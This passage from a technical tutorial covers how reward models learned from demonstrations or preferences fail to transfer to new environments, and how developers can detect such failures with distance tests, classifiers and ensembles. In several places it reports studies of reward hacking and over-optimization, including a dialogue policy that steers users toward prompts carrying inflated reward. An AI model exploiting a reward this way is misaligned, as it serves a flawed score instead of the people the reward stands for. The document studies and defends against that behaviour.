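The theorem applies to any change in dynamics, however small, but a small change causes a large error only if the learned rewards are extreme. With two next states, the error is the change in probability times the gap between their learned rewards. In the example, this is 0.4 × 20 = 8. If the probability moved only from 0.5 to 0.51, an error of 8 would require rewards of 401 and −399. A developer who limits the learned reward to between −10 and 10 limits the error from that 0.01 change to 0.2 at that step, though such errors can add up over a long trajectory.

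Theorem 4.2 also shows that a bad reward exists, but not that training would find it. When several rewards fit the data, the one an algorithm learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others. An algorithm biased toward small or smooth values would probably learn 1 and 1 here. That may be good enough in practice, but the developer is then relying on the algorithm's bias, because the data fit both rewards.

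The theorem applies to demonstrations and to any other data that depend only on the expected returns of actions. Comparisons of clips are different because each clip shows which result occurred. Someone comparing a clip of the robot going straight with one of it going sideways would show no preference, which would rule out a gap of 20. Preference data therefore seem safer than demonstrations when the dynamics change. However, no kind of data constrains the reward for a transition that could not happen in training but can happen in the new environment.

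### Whether a simpler reward avoids the problem

One option is to let the reward depend only on the state and the action, or only on the state. The learned reward then has a single number for "forward" at the corner, so it cannot be made up of an 11 and a −9 that average to 1. Skalse and colleagues agree that redistribution by itself is no longer possible under this restriction.

But Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that some of the ambiguity survives in combination with potential shaping. They add the term

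γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

to the reward, where E is the average over next states under the training dynamics. The result depends only on the state and the action, and demonstrations from the training environment cannot detect the change. Under new dynamics the average of Φ(s') is different, so the term no longer cancels out.

For example, suppose the robot can reach two rooms, X and Y, only through an action that leads to each half the time, and it always leaves after one step. The learned reward is 10 too low for everything in X and 10 too high for everything in Y. These errors can't be detected from the expert's choices inside each room, because all the actions there are off by the same amount. They can't be detected from the choice to enter either, because the two errors cancel. If the action leads to X 90% of the time in a new building, then with a discount factor of 0.9, the learned value of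 entering is too low by 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 7.2. Even a reward that depends only on the state can have this error, because the error depends only on the state.

The restriction still removes many candidates, and in some environments it may remove enough. But it also assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on the next state. If the office staff care whether a parcel lands upright, and the state does not record this, a reward without the next state can't express what they want.

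Other assumptions can help in the same way. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the candidate rewards by assuming that the reward is sparse or has low rank. The experimenters learned rewards in one grid world and optimized them in another with added barriers and "sticky" cells, where every action left the agent in place with probability 0.8. The resulting behaviour was optimal or nearly optimal, and better than that of the baseline methods. Such assumptions are useful when they are true, but the training data may not be enough to check them.

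Skalse and Abate show that demonstrations also cannot guarantee transfer to a new discount factor, because reward shaping that preserves the optimal policies under one discount factor can change them under another. New starting states don't cause this problem in their analysis, but they assume that every state was reachable in training. Their standard for transfer is strict, since the learned reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward. They expect small changes in the dynamics or discount factor to have small effects, and other researchers have since tried to measure the size of these effects.

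### Measuring how much the candidates disagree

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the question into a calculation. They call the set of all rewards that fit the data the feasible set. For each policy that might run in the new environment, they look for the reward in the feasible set under which that policy would lose the most. They then choose the policy whose worst loss is smallest. The loss that remains is the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use:

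min over policies π of max over feasible rewards r of [best return under r − return of π under r]

All returns are measured in the new environment. Suppose every demonstration ended at A, the corridor to A is now closed, and rewards lie between 0 and 10. A robot that always goes to B might lose up to 9 after discounting, as might one that always goes to C. A robot that picks between them at random loses at most 4.5 on average, so the uninformativeness is 4.5. One reliable comparison showing that B is at least as good as C would reduce it to zero.

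Their experiment uses a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person, Alice, values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. Under her reward, always steering right is worth 0.39 more than always steering left. The learner received six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories. The rewards that fit this feedback give values for this difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't determine which policy Alice preferred. The midpoint of the range, 0.20, could be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, as most existing methods do, could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

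Finding the two ends of this range is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently. If both ends have the same sign, the data determine which of the two policies is better. The check is practical when the environment is small enough to list its states and the developer has particular policies to compare. Lazzati and Metelli did not develop an algorithm for the harder task of finding the best policy in new dynamics. Nobody can list every reward that a large neural network might have fitted.

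### Learning from two environments

If data from one environment leaves too many rewards possible, demonstrations from another may help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grid worlds that contain the same two kinds of cell in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, one layout leaves a strictly larger set of candidate rewards than the other. The layout matters because it determines the trade-offs between routes. If every route through an office crosses exactly three metres of carpet, no choice of route can show whether people like the robot to drive on carpet.

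In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) measure whether two environments differ enough for demonstrations from both to determine a reward that transfers. In a finite environment, a reward is a list of numbers, one for each state and action, so it is a point in a high-dimensional space. Some changes to the reward leave the demonstrated behavior the same, so demonstrations from one environment only narrow the true reward to a flat surface in this space. A second environment with the same true reward gives another surface, tilted relative to the first, and the true reward lies where the two meet. If the rewards where they meet differ only by a constant, a reward learned from both environments will work under any dynamics.

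Earlier research checked only whether the surfaces meet in this way. That is enough if the expert's policy is known exactly. But with a finite number of demonstrations, each surface becomes a slab, and two nearly parallel slabs overlap over a long distance.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. In the first environment, the next state is random regardless of the expert's action. In the second, one action in one state very slightly changes the probabilities of the next state. The yes-or-no condition holds, yet the negative of the true reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, because neither expert has much reason to prefer any action. In a third environment, where the actions do control the next state, a policy trained on the negated reward chooses actions that lead away from the state with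 reward 1.

They therefore use principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to surfaces of any dimension. To find them, one takes a direction from each surface such that the two are as closely aligned as possible, measures the angle, and repeats the process with directions perpendicular to those already used. The smallest angle is always zero, since both surfaces contain the constant rewards. The next smallest, θ₂, is the useful one. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, its optimal policy loses at most

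ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

under any dynamics, where η and σ are constants of the problem. The angle makes a big difference. At 60°, dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) multiplies the error by 4, and at 6° by about 365.

With only one expert, the guarantee covers transfer only to similar dynamics. The bound depends on the largest principal angle between the training dynamics and the new ones, which is small if the transition probabilities have changed little. So a developer with two training environments wants a large θ₂ between them, while a developer with only one wants the largest angle between it and the new environment to be small. Developers can compute both angles from the transition probabilities before collecting demonstrations.

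The guarantees are too loose to use as numbers. For the most common kind of expert model, the constant contains the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 4¹², or about 17 million. Still, the angles predicted which pairs of environments produced rewards that transferred better. In a grid world with wind, the experimenters learned rewards from one expert facing a north wind and another facing an east wind. Stronger wind increased θ₂, and the rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls. The experimenters used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations, far more than most robotics projects could collect.

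### A bound for a particular environment

A developer usually has one new environment in mind and wants to know how much the learned reward might lose there. Villin and colleagues bound this loss by the product of two numbers:

loss in environment P ≤ information gain of P × squared confidence radius

Both numbers depend on how much information the demonstrations provide about each direction in which the reward could change. For example, demonstrations in an environment provide a lot of information about the reward for driving on carpet if raising that reward slightly would change the best behaviour there a lot, and none if the best behaviour would stay the same.

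The squared confidence radius limits how far the estimated reward can be from the true one, with the error in each direction weighted by the information collected about that direction. It is larger when the reward has more unknown parts, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations in each round.

The information gain is the largest ratio, across all directions, of the information that P would provide to the information already collected. Suppose the demonstrations have provided 100 units of information about carpet but only 2 about reception versus the loading bay. If the best behaviour in a new building depends on both, and the building would provide 1 unit about each, the ratios are 0.01 and 0.5, so the information gain is 0.5. If it depends only on carpet, the information gain is 0.01. With a squared radius of 0.2, the loss is at most 0.1 in the first building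 and 0.002 in the second. The same reward can therefore be safe in one building and risky in another, and the direction with the largest ratio is where more information is most needed. A high information gain makes the reward riskier to use in P, but it also means that P would be a good place to collect more demonstrations.

This bound covers the environments in which the learner could request demonstrations. For any other environment, the researchers add a term for directions that none of the available environments provide information about. More demonstrations from the available environments do not reduce this term. It is zero only if those environments cover every direction that matters in the new environment, and it is small if the relevant principal angle is small.

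The bound rests on demanding assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as "on carpet" or "at reception", with only the weights unknown. The expert must act almost optimally, with a known degree of randomness, and any shortfall from optimal behavior adds a proportional error. The bound also holds only after the demonstrations have provided enough information in every direction that they can identify. The researchers could not compute when this happens in their experiments, so they set the initial phase to a third of the budget. The information gain depends on the unknown true reward, so a developer has to estimate it from the learned reward.

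Their experiments tested a method that requests the next demonstration wherever the estimated information gain is highest. They used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and collected 100 demonstrations from sets of 10 environments. They then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments:

| Method | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
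| Highest information gain from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Using several environments mattered much more than choosing among them cleverly, except when the training set was uneven. The reward learned from a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, even though the usual argument for learning a reward is that it should transfer better than a copied policy.

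In a second test with 100 small mazes, the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary cells had the same reward. These results support using information gain to choose demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence that the bound would predict the loss in a particular building. The method has so far worked only on small environments with a finite list of states.

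### The constant that preference data cannot detect

For language models, the most important ambiguity is the one that *HelpSteer2* pointed out: comparisons between replies to the same prompt cannot detect a function of the prompt added to the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the proof. If r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and f(x) is the added function, then

exp(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) / [exp(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) + exp(r(x, y₂) + f(x))] = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

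The factor exp(f(x)) appears in every term and cancels, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Suppose two replies to a medical question deserve scores of 3 and 2, and two replies to a legal question deserve 1 and 0. A reward model that gives the medical replies 3 and 2 but the legal replies 6 and 5 still correctly predicts a 73% chance that the better reply in each pair is preferred. But a developer who accepts only replies that score above 4 will accept both legal replies and reject both medical ones.

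The constant doesn't affect ordinary training, because the best policy for each prompt stays the same, but it does affect any use that compares scores from different prompts. So a high average score on prompts from new users is not evidence that the replies are good or that the reward model works on those prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration step before using such scores for safety filters or for deciding which model should answer a question.

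The same problem can affect whole subjects. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains it with a graph in which each comparison links two items. For a fixed set of items, the data determine all the scores up to a single constant if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of preferences leads from any item to any other. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't show how a poem's score relates to a program's. A neural network will still score both on one scale because it uses the same weights for everything, but the relation between the scores comes from the network's inductive bias. Comparisons across prompts, or absolute ratings, would show how the scores relate.

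The constant can also become harmful during training if the language model holds long conversations. Suppose a developer scores each turn and adds up the scores. Each reply influences the user's next message, which determines the constant added to the next turn's score. If legal questions carry an extra 3 points, the policy can raise its total score by steering users towards them. A constant that made no difference for single replies then rewards the wrong behaviour, much as the errors in rooms X and Y did when the dynamics changed.

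### Questions to ask of one's own data

A developer with a large neural network can't compute the feasible set, but can still ask:

1. Which transitions or kinds of content can occur in the new environment but not in the training data? The training data put no direct constraint on the reward there, whatever their type.
2. If the best option from training becomes unavailable, do the data rank the remaining ones? Demonstrations of success often don't.
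3. Did the demonstrator's actions make a real difference to what happened? If not, almost any reward fits, and more demonstrations from the same environment will add little.
4. Will the probabilities of an action's results change? If so, labels on the separate results are worth more than further demonstrations.
5. Will the new training use the same discount factor and similar episode lengths?
6. Will anybody compare or add up scores from different prompts? If so, do any labels connect those prompts?
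7. Can somebody describe a reward that fits all the training data but recommends something unacceptable in the new environment? If so, the most useful label to collect next is one that would rule it out. In the parcel office, that is a comparison of reception with the loading bay.

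## Measuring how far the new environment lies from the training data

After working out what the training data do not determine, a developer can collect examples from the new environment and measure how much they differ from the training examples. This check takes little work because the new examples need no labels. It shows whether the reward model has to extrapolate, but not whether its scores are wrong.

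### Collecting samples without training a policy

For a language model, the obvious source of samples is logged prompts from the new users. A reward model scores a prompt together with a reply, so the developer also has to generate replies with the existing language model. If the language model will use tools, the samples should include what the tools return.

For a robot, the easiest source of data is a policy that moves at random. It tries actions that nobody would choose on purpose, but it rarely gets far. If a route has ten junctions with four exits each, random turns follow it about once in a million attempts. The existing policy covers the usual routes well and little else. A scripted policy, such as "drive up to every door and push", works well for recording failures and rare objects, but only those the developer thought of. It makes sense to use all three and test each set separately,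 because a change that appears in only one set can be missed when they are combined.

All these sources miss the situations that only a policy optimized on the reward would reach. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator trained against a fixed reward model. In the reward model's internal representation, the generated videos were almost completely separate from the real ones, with only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbours belonging to the other group. The generated videos lay beyond the highest-scoring real ones, in a region where the reward model had no training data, and it gave them uniformly high scores. A sample of real videos would have contained nothing from that region. For language models, best-of-n sampling produces replies slightly closer to those of an optimized policy, so the tests below are worth running on the highest-scoring replies as well as on typical ones.

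### Distance in the reward model's features

A reward model turns each input into a long list of numbers, its features, and its last layer computes the score from them. The developer records the features of the old examples and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new example with features s is

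D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The factor Σ⁻¹ scales each difference by the usual variation in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. An example 4 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 1, which is ordinary. An example only 2 units from the mean along the second has a distance of 4. If the features followed a normal distribution, 61% of old examples would have a distance greater than 1, but only about 1 in 3,000 would have a distance greater than 4.

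Real features rarely follow a normal distribution, so it is safer to set the threshold using old examples that were not used to train the reward model or calculate μ and Σ. Suppose the parcel robot's developer has kept back 1,000 old clips, each from a different trip, and ten of them have a distance above 30. A threshold of 30 then gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The developer records 500 clips in the new building, again each from a different trip. If nothing had changed, about 5 would exceed the threshold, and the chance of 11 or more doing so would be only a little over 1%. But 60 exceed it, so roughly 55 of the alarms, or 11% of the clips, reflect a real difference.

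With only 1,000 old clips, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Even 1.7% would produce only 8 or 9 alarms, so the conclusion holds. It would not hold if the 60 clips all came from one trip past the same glass door, so the clips have to come from different trips. An alarm means that the reward model's features are unusual for that clip, but the developer still has to watch the clip to find out why.

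A change can also shift every clip slightly without pushing many of them over the threshold. To detect this, the developer can compare whole batches, for example by their average distance. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) calculates a statistic for each of K batches of old data and raises an alarm if the new batch's statistic falls in the most extreme fraction α. If the new batch comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance of an alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With 50 old batches and α = 5%, that is about 7%.

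Distance to the nearest training examples can be used instead of Mahalanobis distance, and it does not assume that the training data form a single cloud. *DistAL* (2026) found that it predicted which robot attempts would fail better than Mahalanobis distance on the same features, which had an AUROC of 0.71. Those features came from the robot model's image encoder. Image features taken after the language-model part did worse, with an average AUROC of only 0.57. On one benchmark they scored 0.31, which means that failed attempts tended to be closer to the training data than successful ones. The tests did not measure whether distance predicts errors in a learned reward.

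*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that training a network for one task does not encourage it to keep the features that would reveal unfamiliar content. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than chance, because the network gave dogs much the same features as cats. A reward model could likewise give a glass door the features of an open doorway, and then no distance measured in those features would show that the door was unfamiliar.

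A partial remedy is to repeat the test with features from a general-purpose encoder not trained on the reward data. If the new clips are far from the training data in the encoder's features but close to it in the reward model's, the reward model's features do not capture what is new in the clips. That is harmless if the new content is a carpet colour but dangerous if it is a glass door, so these clips are worth inspecting by hand.

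### Energy and density scores

Sometimes a developer can obtain a reward model's scores but not its features. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted a test from image classification that needs only the rewards r₁ and r₂ of two replies to the same prompt:

energy = −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Energy is high when both rewards are low, which the method treats as a sign of unfamiliar input. The developer calculates the energy of held-out old pairs, sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those energies for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and counts how many new pairs exceed it.

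The energy score is partly arbitrary, because comparisons between replies don't determine the constant added to every reward for a prompt. Rewards of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.3, while rewards of −1 and −2 give 0.7, although both pairs predict the same preference. A more serious weakness is that a wrongly inflated reward lowers the energy. Rewards of 9 and 1 give −9.0, which makes the pair look extremely familiar. Flagging only high energy therefore misses the errors that an optimizer would exploit. Flagging unusually low energy as well would catch some of them.

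A density score instead estimates how probable an input is under the old data. For text, a language model fitted to the old replies can provide this estimate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats a reply as outside the reward model's data if it contains any token with zero probability under the preference dataset, and reports that this indicator was effective on replies collected during its own training runs. Because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, a practical version needs a cutoff. The developer can set it so that only 1% of held-out old replies contain a token below it.

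Longer replies trigger more false alarms. If each ordinary token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling below the cutoff, a 100-token reply has about a 1% chance of an alarm and a 1,000-token reply has nearly a 10% chance. The old replies should therefore be about as long as the new ones. High density is also only weak evidence that a reply resembles the training data. Li's group cites earlier findings that generative models can give data from a different source a higher probability than data like their own training set.

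### A classifier for old and new inputs

The most direct test is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and measure its accuracy on inputs it has not trained on. If it does no better than chance, it has detected no difference. To set a threshold, the developer repeats the procedure many times with two random samples of held-out old data and records the accuracy the classifier reaches by luck. Flagging new inputs when the accuracy exceeds the 95th percentile of those results gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

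Unlike a distance, a classifier can learn which features separate the two sets. Li's group found that keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. Those directions differed from one new dataset to another, so they couldn't be chosen from the old data alone, but a developer with unlabelled samples from the new environment can use them to find the right directions. Even so, a linear classifier trained on features from both datasets could not fully separate some of the group's image datasets. If the features don't capture the difference, the classifier has to work from the raw inputs or from another encoder.

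A classifier can also tell the two samples apart by a trivial difference, such as date format or camera resolution. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two datasets of helpful replies in which the preferred replies averaged 56 and 389 tokens. A classifier could probably separate them by length alone. Before drawing any conclusion, the developer should look at the inputs the classifier labels most confidently, match the two samples on any trivial difference and retrain it.

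Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, connect this kind of test to the reward model's error. They train a "critic" to give old and new inputs different scores, while limiting how sharply its output can change. The gap between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance W, which is the average distance one would have to move the old data to make them match the new. Their bound is

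error on new data ≤ error on old data + KW/2

Here the error is the average probability that the reward model gives to the worse reply, and K limits how quickly the reward can change with the input. With an old error of 0.25, K = 2 and W = 0.1, the new error is at most 0.35. With W = 1 the bound is 1.25, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. K is also hard to determine for a large network, and the bound assumes that the true reward is the same in both settings.

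Wu and Choudhury used the critic to train the reward model, adjusting the reward model's features until old and new inputs looked alike. Across languages, this raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. After such training, a classifier test on the same features is no longer useful, because the training removes the difference between old and new inputs whether or not it removes the reward model's errors.

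If no samples from the new environment exist yet, a developer can generate synthetic ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) adds a second output to a reward model and trains it on synthetic outliers to classify inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. The detector may instead learn to recognize the method used to make the outliers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) guards against this by testing detectors on altered replies whose added notes share no vocabulary with the notes used for calibration.

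### A change in what people want

Suppose the new building has the same corridors and parcels as the old one, but the staff no longer have fixed desks and want everything left at reception. Every clip looks the same as before, but the true reward now ranks B above A. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in the right answer for a given input. No unlabelled test can detect real drift that occurs without virtual drift, because the test's result depends only on the inputs.

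Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, confirmed this with records of 1.37 million loans. When he changed the outcomes but left the applicants' data alone, the readings of four monitors of the inputs and the model's predictions did not change in any period. The experiment concerned credit scoring, but the same reasoning applies to rewards.

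Reweighting the old data doesn't help either. It is a common correction when some inputs have become more frequent, but *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it has no difference to correct for if the inputs are the same. The paper tested models that act only on high-confidence predictions. After a moderate change that left the inputs the same, fresh labels restored precision, but the models then acted on only about half as many inputs.

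Recording more context can make some of these changes detectable. If each input states which office the robot is in, or whether a legal question came from a lawyer or a member of the public, a new group of people also produces new inputs. Detecting those inputs shows only that the group is new, so somebody still has to ask what its members want.

Inputs and preferences often change together. Le's group moved reward models between datasets meant to capture the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Even with the original labels, models trained on another dataset scored 5.2 percentage points lower on average than models trained on the target dataset. The datasets differed in prompts, reply lengths and labelling. One used people's choices between two replies, while another used ratings based on GPT-4. These results don't show how much of the loss came from unfamiliar inputs,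 which a detector might have caught, and how much came from different preferences.

### Harmful and harmless changes

A real change in the inputs may do no harm. Nguyen's group tested this with models that make predictions from tabular data, not with learned rewards. They counted a change as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and they tested seven harmful changes and seven that reduced accuracy by less or improved it. They set the alarm thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5% on unchanged data. The table gives average alarm rates for three standard detectors and their own method, CALD, with the model TabICL.

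| Detector | Alarms on harmless changes | Alarms on harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% | 64% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |
| Energy | 70% | 88% |
| CALD | 43% | 95% |

Mahalanobis distance raised more alarms on the harmless changes than on the harmful ones. CALD did better. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on labelled old examples, which is easier when the new batch is unfamiliar. But CALD still raised alarms on large harmless changes, and its results are probably inflated because the researchers chose its learning rates using data they knew had shifted.

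There is a proof that no detector that works on features can perfectly separate shifts that lower accuracy from shifts that don't. Accuracy falls only if inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes, but such a detector responds to movement anywhere.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a learned reward. If the new office has blue carpet throughout, every clip may raise an alarm even though the reward for delivering parcels is still right. If the corridor to A closes instead, the robot drives only to B and C. The old data contain a few trips to each, so there may be no alarm, even though the faulty parcel reward now leads the robot to take every parcel to the loading bay.

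*Generalization Analogies* (2023), a study of reward models for instruction-following, suggests that this happens with language models too. It tested 69 distribution shifts, some extreme and others designed to expose particular mistakes. The reward models did remarkably well on the extreme shifts but often failed on some of the targeted ones, such as prompts that offered the model "$100" or a free personal trainer for answering incorrectly, so the size of a shift poorly predicted how much harm it did. Even with several techniques meant to improve generalization, results were close to chance or worse on 6 of 15 shifts.

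### How well the detectors work on reward models

There is little evidence on reward models themselves. LeVine's group provided an early baseline by testing a reward model trained to judge English summaries. They translated the prompts, the replies or both into French, Spanish and German, then measured the reward model's accuracy and how well the energy score detected the translated examples. The last column shows the share of translated examples classified as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the original ones, following the usual definition of the measure they report.

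| Translated part | Reward model's accuracy | AUROC of the energy score | Shifted examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.3% | – | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 0.63 | 71.5% |
| Replies | 65.7% | 0.73 | 71.5% |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.77 | 60.2% |

Unfamiliar replies reduced the learned reward's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did, so there is good reason to test more than logged prompts. The energy score missed most of the shifted examples in every case, so it could not reliably pick out individual replies, though it might still detect a change across a large batch.

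LeVine's group also replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. With a moderate number of changes to the replies, the reward model became overconfident because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the text was badly garbled. The energy score also worked better on badly garbled text, so low confidence and the energy score were both weakest as warnings for moderate changes, which a developer is most likely to overlook. The study used one model and machine-translated text, and translation errors may have affected the results.

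Later research has tested larger models and feature distances, but mostly on policies that had already trained on the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured how far replies moved from those of the initial model during training. It covered four language models and fifteen datasets, and used GPT-4 to identify replies that exploited the reward. In a reward model specially trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences, those replies had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate the two groups clearly. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitation, so developers can't assume that Mahalanobis distance will identify it there.

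*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether distance predicts later failure. The researchers prepared three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, measured how far each version's replies were from a reward model's training data, and then optimized each version on mathematics problems. The version whose replies were closest to the training data scored worst on their measure of reward hacking, with 145.8 compared with 31.1 for the furthest version. The reward models in their ensemble also disagreed most about the closest version, a kind of signal discussed in the next section.

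This is weak evidence that familiar replies are dangerous, because there were only three versions and parts of the paper describe the same replies as far from the training data. The measured gap between learned and true reward was also negative for most of the training, which doesn't look like reward hacking. But the result also doesn't support the opposite assumption, that a short distance makes a reward safe to optimize.

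## Estimating the reward model's uncertainty with ensembles and related methods

A distance test can show that an input is unusual, but a reward model may score unusual inputs correctly and familiar ones wrongly. To check the scores themselves, a developer can train several reward models for the same task and see whether they disagree about which of two new replies is better. If they disagree, the training data did not determine which reply should score higher. This check requires no labels from the new environment and no policy training.

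### Label noise and missing data

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that people prefer one reply to another because people are split, as they might be over two good poems. This is label noise, and more labels would only confirm the 50%. The model may also predict 50% because its training data contains nothing like these replies. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would reduce. A single model's prediction doesn't distinguish label noise from epistemic uncertainty.

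Several models can. If model k gives the first reply a probability pₖ of being preferred, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + variance of pₖ

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the first term estimates the label noise and the second measures the models' disagreement. If four models all give 0.5, the total is 0.25 and all of it is label noise. If two give 0.1 and two give 0.9, the total is again 0.25, but now 0.09 is label noise and 0.16 is disagreement.

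Only disagreement among the ensemble's members suggests that the new environment contains something the training data did not cover. A developer who flagged every pair with a predicted preference near 50% would mostly collect pairs whose options are about equally good. Both measures can be useful for choosing which new examples to label. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which studied models that score each step of a solution, found that the two measures complement each other.

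### The ensemble procedure

The developer trains several reward models for the same task, often five or ten, and makes them differ in some way. They can start from different random seeds, train on different random resamples of the comparisons, or use different pretrained language models. For each new pair of replies, the developer subtracts each member's score for the second reply from its score for the first. This difference is the member's margin, m. The mean margin m̄ is the ensemble's verdict, and the standard deviation of the margins measures the disagreement:

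spread = √(Σ(mₖ − m̄)² / (K − 1)), where K is the number of members.

The procedure uses margins because comparisons don't determine a constant for each prompt, and each member may learn a different one. Suppose one member scores two replies 3 and 2, and another scores them 8 and 7. Their raw scores differ by 5, but both give a margin of 1 and predict the same preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum of such raw scores is meaningless. They needed a score for each reply, so they added a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to (r₁ + r₂)², which pushes the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. But the penalty applies only to training prompts, so the constants may differ again on new kinds of prompt. Margins avoid this problem because the constant cancels, as it also does for a robot if the two clips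 are equally long.

Suppose five reward models for the parcel robot score three pairs of clips from a new building. A positive margin favours the first clip.

| First clip and second clip | Margins | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving down the middle of a corridor; scraping along its wall | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| Squeezing between stacked crates; going around them | 2.0, −0.5, 1.5, −1.0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.27 |
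| Driving straight at a glass door; going around it | 1.4, 1.5, 1.3, 1.6, 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

All five members rank the first pair correctly. On the second, three score the first clip higher and two the second, so somebody should label such pairs before the robot trains on the reward. All five rank the third pair incorrectly. No training clip showed a glass door, and every member scores it like an open doorway. The spread is the same as for the first pair, so no threshold on it would accept the first pair and reject the third. The mean is higher, which implies an 80% chance that people prefer the first clip, compared with 75% for the first pair.

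With only five members, the spread is also imprecise. If the margins follow a normal distribution, a measured spread of 0.16 is compatible with a true spread of about 0.09 to 0.45. The average spread over many pairs is more reliable than the spread for any one pair. Held-out old pairs can provide the threshold for a large spread, as they did for the distances in the previous section.

An ensemble can also improve the reward itself, as averaging did in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid. Some developers also subtract the ensemble's spread from the reward during training, which a later section covers. Both uses, like the check described here, depend on the members making different errors.

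### How well disagreement tracks error

An early test with language models was discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used several methods to select 4,096 training examples from 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. One method selected the comparisons with predictions closest to 50%, and another those on which the ensemble members disagreed most. Neither did significantly better than random selection.

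To find out why, they built a test with known answers. They trained one model on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. This let them measure each ensemble's error separately from the label noise. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variance in the error. The average predictions were still well calibrated, so predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that disagreement between members is informative.

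Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar, since all had started from the same pretrained language model with only the last layer set at random. Resampling the comparisons for each member made no significant difference. Christiano's group had used a similar method to choose comparisons in simulated robotics and Atari games, where networks usually start from scratch, and it had helped in about three-quarters of the tasks. Gleave and Irving's negative result comes from one task, summarization, and from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

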